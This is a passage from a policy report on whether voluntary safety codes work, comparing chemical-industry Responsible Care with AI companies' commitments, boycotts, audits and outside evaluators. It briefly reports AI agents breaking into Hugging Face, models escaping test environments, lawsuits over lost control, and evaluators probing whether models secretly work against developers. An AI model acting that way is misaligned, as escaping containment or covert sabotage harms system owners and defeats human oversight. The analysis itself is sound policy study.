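A modest code can weaken demands for a law. In experiments with American voters, environmental activists and government officials, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz told some participants that companies had adopted a voluntary environmental programme. This made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined. Even activists and officials reacted this way, though they should know how weak such programmes can be. The experiments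 measured opinions, not what legislatures did.

The chemical industry openly uses its code as an argument against regulation. In the American Chemistry Council's press release *ACC Members Are Safer and Cleaner Than Ever Before*, an official said that Responsible Care removes the need for "unnecessary and duplicative regulatory burden". The council cited the programme again in March 2025, when it welcomed the EPA's move to revisit a 2024 rule on preventing chemical accidents (Indian Chemical News' *ACC welcomes regulatory action to get chemical safety program back on track* (2025)). The argument has some basis, because the evidence that Responsible Care prevents accidents is better than the evidence that it reduces pollution. But the favourable study covers only the years up to 2001, and later outside audits had no measurable effect on accidents.

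If a code that depends on the threat of a law persuades people that the law is unnecessary, the threat fades, and so does firms' reason to keep the code. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) avoided this problem because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already existed and remained in place after the industry began to inspect itself.

### What the effective substitutes have in common

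King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people who can see what a company does and have no stake in hiding it. The later history of Responsible Care shows that information alone is not enough. Its auditors were outsiders and could enter the plants, but a company that failed an audit stood to lose little. Universities could cancel a contract, and independent investigators told them what had happened in Honduras. INPO belongs to the companies it inspects, so it is hardly an outsider, but an actual outsider with the power to close a plant backed it.

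It also helps if only a few people have to agree. A few dozen chief executives can meet in one room, and a university can end a contract without persuading its students to stop buying sweatshirts. There were also only a few Amazon soy traders. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) lists a small number of companies and wide participation among the conditions for success. It bases this on 23 schemes, most of which nobody had independently evaluated, and it left out schemes that had failed.

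Some of the OECD's strongest examples are in financial services, where a company may have to join a scheme to get a licence and can lose the licence for breaking the rules. Such a scheme can work for companies without consumer brands, but joining is not really voluntary if a company needs the licence to operate. At the other extreme, a small chemical maker with hundreds of competitors and no dominant customer can ignore an industry code with little consequence unless a regulator takes an interest.

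## Consumer pressure on AI companies

Unlike chemical makers, the best-known AI companies deal directly with hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026. If consumer pressure can make any company keep its commitments, it should be more likely to work on OpenAI than on most. But most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and a growing share of OpenAI's revenue comes from businesses, which may weaken that pressure.

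### Who pays the AI companies

OpenAI entered 2026 with about 60 per cent of its revenue from consumers and 40 per cent from businesses. In April its chief revenue officer expected the two to be equal by the end of the year (Dresser, 2026, *The next phase of enterprise AI*). Business revenue caught up months early, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that in November the finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the split was even. Since third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, consumers were paying OpenAI about $5 billion a quarter.

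Nearly all of that revenue comes from a minority of users. About 100 million people, or 8.5 per cent of weekly users, pay for ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A subscriber at $20 a month brings in $240 a year. OpenAI began testing advertisements in February, and by August they were bringing in nearly $1 billion a year, or roughly a dollar for each free user. A free user who leaves therefore costs OpenAI very little in the short run, and may save it money on computing.

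Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, depends much less on consumers. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to how much they use its models. This only approximates the share from businesses, because companies also buy subscriptions and individual programmers can pay by use. The share from large customers is a better guide. Those spending at least $100,000 a year supplied 74 per cent of revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO*. The other 26 per cent came from both small firms and individuals, so the consumer share must be lower than that.

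A few business customers could hurt Anthropic far more than a consumer boycott could. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. They paid an average of around $1.7 billion each, roughly what nine million people would have paid for a $20 monthly subscription over the same period. Anthropic also made 47 per cent of its 2025 sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, according to *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (Reuters, 2026).

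At Google, Meta and xAI, the AI is part of a larger consumer business. Google builds its Gemini models into its search engine and Android phones, and Meta has put an assistant into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Both companies earn most of their money from advertisers, so consumers who object can usually withdraw only their attention, not money. They can easily delete the Gemini app, but to cost Google much they would have to give up its search engine too. Google also owns part of Anthropic and resells its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so it would get some of the benefit if Gemini users moved to Claude. Elon Musk's xAI offers its chatbot, Grok, inside the social network X, which is under the same ownership, and people who leave X over Grok lose their followers there.

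### The ChatGPT boycott

The QuitGPT campaign began urging people to abandon ChatGPT in January 2026 but became big news only at the end of February. Anthropic had asked the US Department of Defense for legal guarantees that its models would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*.

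The best figures on the reaction come from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February from the day before, compared with an average daily change of 9 per cent over the previous month. Downloads fell by 13 per cent, and Claude reached first place in Apple's US app store.

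Sensor Tower did not publish the number of uninstalls, so the 295 per cent rise is hard to interpret. If one user in a thousand removes the app on an ordinary day, about four in a thousand would have done so that Saturday. Downloads had risen by 14 per cent on the Friday, so the next day's fall only took them back to about Thursday's level. Daily use of the app in America was just 2 per cent lower than a week earlier, measured by number of users, although visits to the website were down by 17 per cent. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, so some people who uninstalled ChatGPT may have kept paying for it.

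Claude had also made most of its climb to first place before the dispute. It ranked 124th on 28 January and moved up only about 20 places in the final week. Those last places are the hardest to gain, and US downloads of Claude did rise by 37 per cent on the Friday and 51 per cent on the Saturday. But ChatGPT fell only to second place, where it was still easy to find, whereas Bud Light lost shelf space as its sales fell. ChatGPT's mobile audience was also still 60 times as large as Claude's.

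### What the boycott could have cost

QuitGPT's organisers claimed 2.5 million participants in early March. They counted anyone who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott online, so the number who left was probably much smaller. Even 2.5 million people would have been less than 0.3 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users.

The blogger Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, estimated what OpenAI would lose in a boycott four times that size. If 10 million people left and 5 per cent of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscribers and $10 million a month. Alberto put the loss at 0.33 per cent of OpenAI's 2026 revenue target of about $30 billion, which is about right for the ten months that remained of the year. Over a full year the loss would be $120 million, or 0.4 per cent.

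The weakest assumption is that boycotters are no more likely than other users to pay. People who care enough about a chatbot to quit it in protest may well use it more, and may be more likely to subscribe. If all 2.5 million claimed participants had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, or 2 per cent of its target. That loss would have been noticeable but smaller than the 5 per cent loss of sales in the shoe example, and the real figure was almost certainly far lower.

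### What lasted

ChatGPT's market share fell below 50 per cent for the first time in June 2026, according to *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (Hale, 2026). The QuitGPT boycott was still going, but the timing alone does not show that it caused the fall. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that by then QuitGPT was campaigning more generally about OpenAI's power and influence.

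But the decline had begun long before. By a different measure, ChatGPT's share of the American market for chatbot apps fell from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent in January 2026, while Gemini's grew from 14.7 to 25.2 per cent. A protest over the Pentagon should mainly have helped Claude, but Gemini was still gaining in June, which suggests that many people were simply trying a rival product they liked. Claude remained a small consumer product. The research company Emarketer forecast that 5.4 per cent of American internet users would use it in 2026, compared with 36.6 per cent for ChatGPT and 27.4 per cent for Gemini, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

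OpenAI's business kept growing. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that revenue grew 18 per cent in the second quarter. The first-quarter revenue in the table is calculated from that growth rate.

| Measure | Around the time of the boycott | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users | 900 million | 1.2 billion |
| Paying customers | About 50 million | About 100 million |
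| Quarterly revenue | $5.7 billion (first quarter) | $10 billion (third quarter) |
| Consumer share of revenue | Just under 60% | About 50% |

The consumer share fell because business sales grew faster. Consumer sales themselves rose by 20 per cent between the second and third quarters.

OpenAI had a weak first half of the year, and Anthropic overtook it in quarterly revenue. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, blamed this on coding tools, where he said OpenAI was hardly "in the conversation" (Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*). Brockman has reason to prefer that explanation to a boycott, but it is consistent with Anthropic's sales, which more than doubled in the second quarter to $11.6 billion and came mostly from large business customers. The boycott may still have had a lasting effect, because ChatGPT might have grown even faster without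 it, but any such effect was too small to distinguish from the growth of the market and the competition from Gemini.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made some concessions. On 2 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would amend the agreement to say that its systems must not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of Americans. He also admitted that it had rushed the announcement. But OpenAI kept the contract, and many of the boycotters objected to the contract itself.

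Altman announced the amendment two days after the peak in uninstalls, before anyone could know how much the boycott would cost. This fits Brayden King's view that companies give in to protect their reputation more than their sales. But OpenAI also faced pressure from some of its own employees, who had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, and AI researchers are harder to replace than $20 subscribers. The timing doesn't show which kind of pressure led to the amendment.

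The boycott is also only indirect evidence about voluntary safety codes. Customers were punishing OpenAI for a military contract that it had announced itself. If a company quietly skipped a safety test it had promised to run, its chatbot would work just as well, and few users would hear about its low compliance score. The customers who moved to Claude are slightly better evidence for the brand argument, since they were rewarding a company for sticking to limits it had set for itself. But Anthropic's stand was front-page news because the government had punished it, and most safety commitments never get such publicity.

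### Grok's sexualised images

In the weeks before the boycott, an AI product did obvious harm to identifiable people. From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly, where the people pictured and everyone they knew could see them.

On 9 January 2026 X restricted the image tool in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of images but also made the tool a benefit of subscribing, and the British government called the change insulting to victims. Over the next few days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the British communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, and California's attorney general opened another. On 14 January X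 said it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, for all users, including subscribers.

The order of events suggests that governments were the main cause of the change. Three US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, which would have cut off many users at once, but both apps stayed available. Apple and Google may still have applied pressure in private. There is little sign that customers forced the change. Grok's share of the American chatbot app market rose from 1.6 per cent to 15.2 per cent in the year to January, though a yearly comparison could hide some users leaving during the scandal.

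Consumer pressure on xAI was always likely to be weak, because the people Grok harmed were mostly not the people paying for it. A woman whose photograph was altered by a stranger can't cancel the stranger's subscription. Some of Grok's customers wanted the very images that the public objected to, so a promise to block them could lose xAI business. Clothing companies don't face this problem when they promise to stop using sweatshops, because their customers don't prefer shirts made in them.

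Government pressure did not fully solve the problem either. Weeks after X announced the new limits, journalists testing Grok could still get it to produce sexualised images of real people.

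## How well AI companies have kept their safety commitments

AI companies have made public safety promises, although few of their customers would notice a breach. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the Biden White House on eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous abilities, and to let outsiders do the same. They also promised to share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models, reward people who report flaws, and help the public recognise AI-generated audio and images. The remaining promises were to publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

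The White House created no way to check whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company that never built such a model had no commitments to keep. The September version covered models more powerful than each company's own best existing model.

### Scores for disclosure

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

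OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 per cent. The average was about 53 per cent. The paper's summary gives 53 per cent in one version and 54 per cent in the published one, but the 16 individual scores average 52.5 per cent.

These scores measure what companies disclosed. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company that guarded its models well but told nobody could therefore score zero.

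Eleven companies scored zero on model weight security, but these scores probably overstate the neglect. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, but the developer has good reason to protect such an expensive asset whether or not it has signed a code. Describing its defences in detail could also help a thief, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. Still, some disclosure is evidently possible, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points.

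A company can also score highly despite poor conduct. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o, a model it released in 2024, into one week. An OpenAI whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own documents, so these accounts could not affect OpenAI's score.

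The researchers also gave credit for small steps. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Transformer found similar problems with the programmes that Google, Microsoft and Meta ran to reward people for reporting flaws. These programmes excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

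Companies were most willing to publish information that helps them sell their products. All 16 described what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk named in the commitments. Those two were also the only companies with agreements to share non-public information with the government.

### Testing the brand claim on the scores

If fear of how consumers will react makes companies keep their promises, consumer-facing companies should score higher. Wang and colleagues did not test this, so the grouping and averages below are this report's own, calculated from their scores. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that four of the largest AI developers founded in July 2023 to work on safety.

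| Company | Score | Counted as | Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | Consumer-facing | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | Business-facing | Yes |
| Google | 76.7% | Consumer-facing | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | Consumer-facing | Yes |
| Amazon | 66.7% | Consumer-facing | Yes |
| Meta | 66.7% | Consumer-facing | Yes |
| IBM | 53.3% | Business-facing | No |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | Business-facing | No |
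| Salesforce | 50.0% | Business-facing | No |
| Cohere | 43.3% | Business-facing | No |
| Adobe | 36.7% | Consumer-facing | No |
| Inflection | 36.7% | Consumer-facing | No |
| Palantir | 36.7% | Business-facing | No |
| Scale AI | 36.7% | Business-facing | No |
| Stability AI | 36.7% | Business-facing | No |
| Apple | 13.3% | Consumer-facing | No |

The eight consumer-facing companies average 56.7 per cent and the eight business-facing ones 48.3 per cent. This gap is weak evidence for the brand argument, because a random split of the 16 scores into two groups of eight would produce one at least as large about two times in five.

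The gap also reverses when Forum members and non-members are considered separately. Among non-members, consumer-facing companies average 28.9 per cent and business-facing ones 43.8 per cent. Among members, the five consumer-facing companies average 73.3 per cent, and Anthropic, the only business-facing member, scores 80 per cent. Consumer-facing companies score higher overall only because most of them belong to the Forum, whose members average 74.4 per cent.

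Anthropic is hard to classify because it also has a well-known chatbot. Counting it as consumer-facing widens the overall gap to 59.3 against 43.8 per cent. The comparison outside the Forum doesn't change, but it includes only three consumer-facing companies. One of them, Apple, signed a year after the first group and had five months to publish anything before the researchers stopped looking. The other two average 36.7 per cent, which is still below the average for business-facing companies.

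The scoring also favoured business-facing companies in one respect. Four of the 30 indicators concern labels for AI-generated sound and pictures, and companies whose models generate neither mostly received full marks anyway. Without those four indicators, consumer-facing companies' overall lead grows to 52 per cent against 41, but outside the Forum business-facing companies still lead by 36 per cent to 23.

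Forum membership predicts the scores far better than a consumer brand does, but it may not have raised them. Most members earned a point for sharing information about risks just by belonging, but this added only 3 percentage points to their scores. The Forum also publishes technical advice on keeping such commitments. However, its members are mostly very large companies that build the most capable models, and they may have had more safety work to describe before they signed anything. Wang and colleagues suspect that selection also partly explains the high scores of the July 2023 signatories, who averaged 69 per cent.

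### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise, and four more joined later. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set a limit on the risks the company would tolerate from its models, and explain how it would test for those risks and what it would do as a model approached the limit. If a company could not keep the risk below its own limit, it would not develop or release the model.

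Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so their promise was mostly to continue. The South Korean internet company Naver and Magic, a small American start-up that builds coding models, followed in the summer of 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published theirs in the last days before the Paris summit. Elon Musk's xAI produced only a draft by the deadline, promised a final version within three months, and released it in August 2025. Several signatories published nothing in time, including the open-weight developers Mistral and Zhipu.

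Whether a company had a consumer brand is a poor guide to when it published its safety framework. Magic had almost no public profile, but it published its framework seven months before Meta and Microsoft. The deadline seems to have mattered more, since so many companies published just before it.

It is harder to judge whether a company has complied with a safety framework than whether it has published one, because each company sets its own limits. In March 2025 Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available weeks before it published a report on the model's safety. Sixty British politicians later accused it of breaking its Seoul promises. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and the Seoul text was loose enough for both sides to have a plausible argument.

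Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It also removed mass persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard to cover fewer kinds of thieves, shortly before the standard first applied to one of its models. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards were not ready, arguing that a pause would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on.

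OpenAI and Anthropic were both worried about competitors, as Mattel had been because of the cost of its factory code. A safety framework costs more to keep when rivals don't have to keep one, so *C* in the inequality can rise even if the company's own promises stay the same. Neither company visibly lost customers over these changes.

### A European code backed by law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code. Signatories can use the code to show that they obey the Act, while other companies have to show this another way. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

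OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, as did business suppliers such as IBM, Cohere and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest, especially the copyright rules.

Meta's refusal counts against the argument that having a consumer brand makes a company more likely to accept a voluntary code. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp are among the best-known consumer products in the world, yet Meta publicly rejected a code that companies with little name recognition had accepted. It must have expected few users to leave because of the refusal.

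In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At the rate OpenAI was earning in the third quarter of 2026, 3 per cent would be about $1.2 billion, twice what it would have lost in a year if all 2.5 million claimed participants in the ChatGPT boycott had cancelled a subscription. This comparison slightly overstates the law's force because regulators rarely impose the maximum, but they can also demand documents, which subscribers cannot.

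### The White House accord of 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta then reported their own incidents of models getting out of test environments. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new term for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

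The accord is 308 words long. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control:

1. Technical controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
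4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord has no penalties, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own.

Brand strength does not predict who signed the accord either. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the draft, a year after Meta had refused the European code. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips to other businesses, helped gather support. Microsoft and Amazon are household names and had signed in 2023, but neither signed this time, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord. The chip maker AMD and the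 software company Palantir also attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Zuckerberg defended the accord as a beginning that the whole industry could accept. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for slower development, also described it as only a start. Trump's adviser David Sacks was more satisfied and said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

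Critics doubt that companies can police themselves. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the US Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press in a story carried by KSL that self-regulation had consistently failed. She added that the 2023 commitments had at least included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, said the accord was no substitute for law when companies release new models within weeks of each other. The 2023 commitments, however, did not require an outside auditor to check a company's controls as a whole, and Wang and colleagues had criticised them as impossible to verify.

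At first the accord had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company has promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
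| Publish a timetable for its technical controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt basic internal standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have a board committee meet and review compliance | January 2027 |

Most of these promises are easy for outsiders to check, which makes them better than many of the 2023 commitments. But a company can meet every deadline without making a model safer, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

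The public will know even less about another voluntary scheme, which Trump ordered in June. The government examines the most capable models before their release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House decided to show the details only to participating companies. Without access to the rules, customers can't punish a company for breaking them.

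### Outside evaluators in Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone furthest in letting outsiders examine their work. In October Anthropic gave company computers, office space and access to internal systems to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models.

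Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's findings but cannot veto them, and METR can say publicly if it disagrees with a redaction. These are better terms than most factory auditors have. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs permission to publish.

In September Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can use unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each is studying. Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

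Several researchers think this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations.

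Publication rules also limit what the evaluators can reveal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi sets out Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. thezvi praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but considers Altman's original promise unmet.

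Evaluators like these raise *p*, the chance that somebody discovers a breach and makes it public, but they do not directly raise *L*, the loss that follows. Responsible Care had the same weakness after it brought in outside auditors. The AI companies also choose their own evaluators, and could decline to renew an arrangement with an evaluator whose findings embarrassed them.

### Employees, investors and regulators

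Employees know things about an AI company that its customers do not. If managers cut a safety test short, the people running it notice immediately, as the GPT-4o whistleblower did. In July 2026, staff from rival AI companies jointly asked the US government to support ways of pacing AI development (Fortune, 2026). In September, an Anthropic engineer resigned and called for a pause. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then called for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators the same month.

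The sequence fits the idea that companies respond to staff who are hard to replace, but employees' power has limits. *The New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In October OpenAI fired three researchers, who posted that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Rivalry between companies could also explain Altman's promise, because Anthropic had just made a similar one.

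Investors can push companies to keep their safety commitments or to drop them. When Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, its draft prospectus warned that its technology could pose catastrophic risks. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could make confident decisions about safety. Some critics thought that the two companies' public calls for caution were partly meant to please investors. But at a San Francisco event in October, founders and venture capitalists welcomed the government's hands-off policy because they expected it to raise profits. Investors who want growth may also welcome a company's decision to drop a costly safety commitment.

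Regulators have the clearest means of punishing a company, and the accord leaves room for future laws. The companies may hope to make such laws seem unnecessary, as chemical makers did with Responsible Care. But the threat of federal regulation was weaker than in 2023. Trump had repealed Biden's executive order on AI, cancelled a requirement to share safety test results with the government, and tried to block state regulation. If the companies were acting mainly out of fear of new federal rules, they should have been promising less, but they were inviting evaluators into their offices.

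Existing law may be the more serious threat. After the September lunch, the FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the investigation will compel executives to testify about potentially unfair or deceptive practices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state called 80 incidents of lost control, in the same week that the company announced its four evaluators. The lawsuit is very unlikely to have caused the agreements, because Altman had promised evaluators two months earlier and OpenAI itself linked the agreements to the accord.

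Laws against deception can make it legally risky to break a voluntary promise, since a company that publicly claims to run a safety test but skips it may have misled its customers. The US Federal Trade Commission can act even if no customers notice the breach or stop buying. However, the legal risk gives lawyers a reason to keep promises vague, and these laws do little about companies that have promised nothing.

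## Open-weight AI developers and others outside the commitments

OpenAI can withdraw a faulty version of ChatGPT because the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls. When the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, it permanently loses the ability to recall the model, watch for misuse, cut off a user or strengthen a weak safeguard, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute. People can run copies on private machines and can often easily undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

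The final user may also never learn who made the model. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* reports that in October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive said the company relied heavily on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Someone booking a room would have little reason to know this, so to that customer Alibaba is an unbranded producer, even though it is one of the best-known companies in China.

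Developers of open-weight models also have less revenue at stake, because anyone can run their models without paying them. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes programmers' requests to hundreds of models, closed models earned 96 per cent of revenue between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

### Who publishes weights

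Some large firms with consumer brands release model weights alongside their closed products. Meta's Llama models were the most prominent open-weight family until early 2025. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also released open-weight models, and Amazon released its first, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Angry customers could abandon these companies' other products.

Specialist labs such as France's Mistral sell mainly to businesses, so few shoppers know their names. Among Chinese labs, Alibaba and Tencent are household names at home, while Zhipu (called Z.ai abroad) sells mostly to businesses. DeepSeek was little known until January 2025, when its chatbot briefly overtook ChatGPT in Apple's app store. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, has since published some of its best ones, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

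Many people modify other developers' models and share the results, often under a pseudonym. Alibaba's models have more of these user-made variants than Google's and Meta's combined, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). No one has asked these people to sign a code, and most have no company name to damage.

### Who signed what

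The first 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments included several open-weight developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi organisation that develops the Falcon models. Four more companies had joined by February 2025, according to MLex (2025). Three of them, Nvidia and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI, release weights.

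| Code | Open-weight developers that signed | Some that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent |
| Seoul, later signatories | 01.AI, MiniMax, Nvidia | The same four |
| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and others | Developers outside China |
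| EU code of practice, 2025 | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Meta |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI | Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, all Chinese developers |

Companies that did not sign a set of commitments had not always refused, since the White House accord was an American event and the Chinese commitments were for Chinese companies. But *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) recounts that the organisers of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, and only one of them, Zhipu, signed. Under the brand argument, Alibaba or Tencent would have been more likely to sign, since they have far more consumers than Zhipu.

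Seventeen Chinese companies signed their own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. Like the Seoul signatories, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities by attacking them, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up teams responsible for safety. They also promised to take suitable precautions with open-source releases. Unlike the Seoul text, the Chinese one does not centre on limits to the risk a company will accept, or on what the company will do if a model exceeds them.

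The pressure to make these promises came mainly from the state. The think tank that announced them belongs to China's industry ministry, which also guides the industry alliance that led the work. Singer notes that an earlier pledge from the same alliance became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Like some chemical companies, a Chinese company may therefore sign because it expects a similar law to follow.

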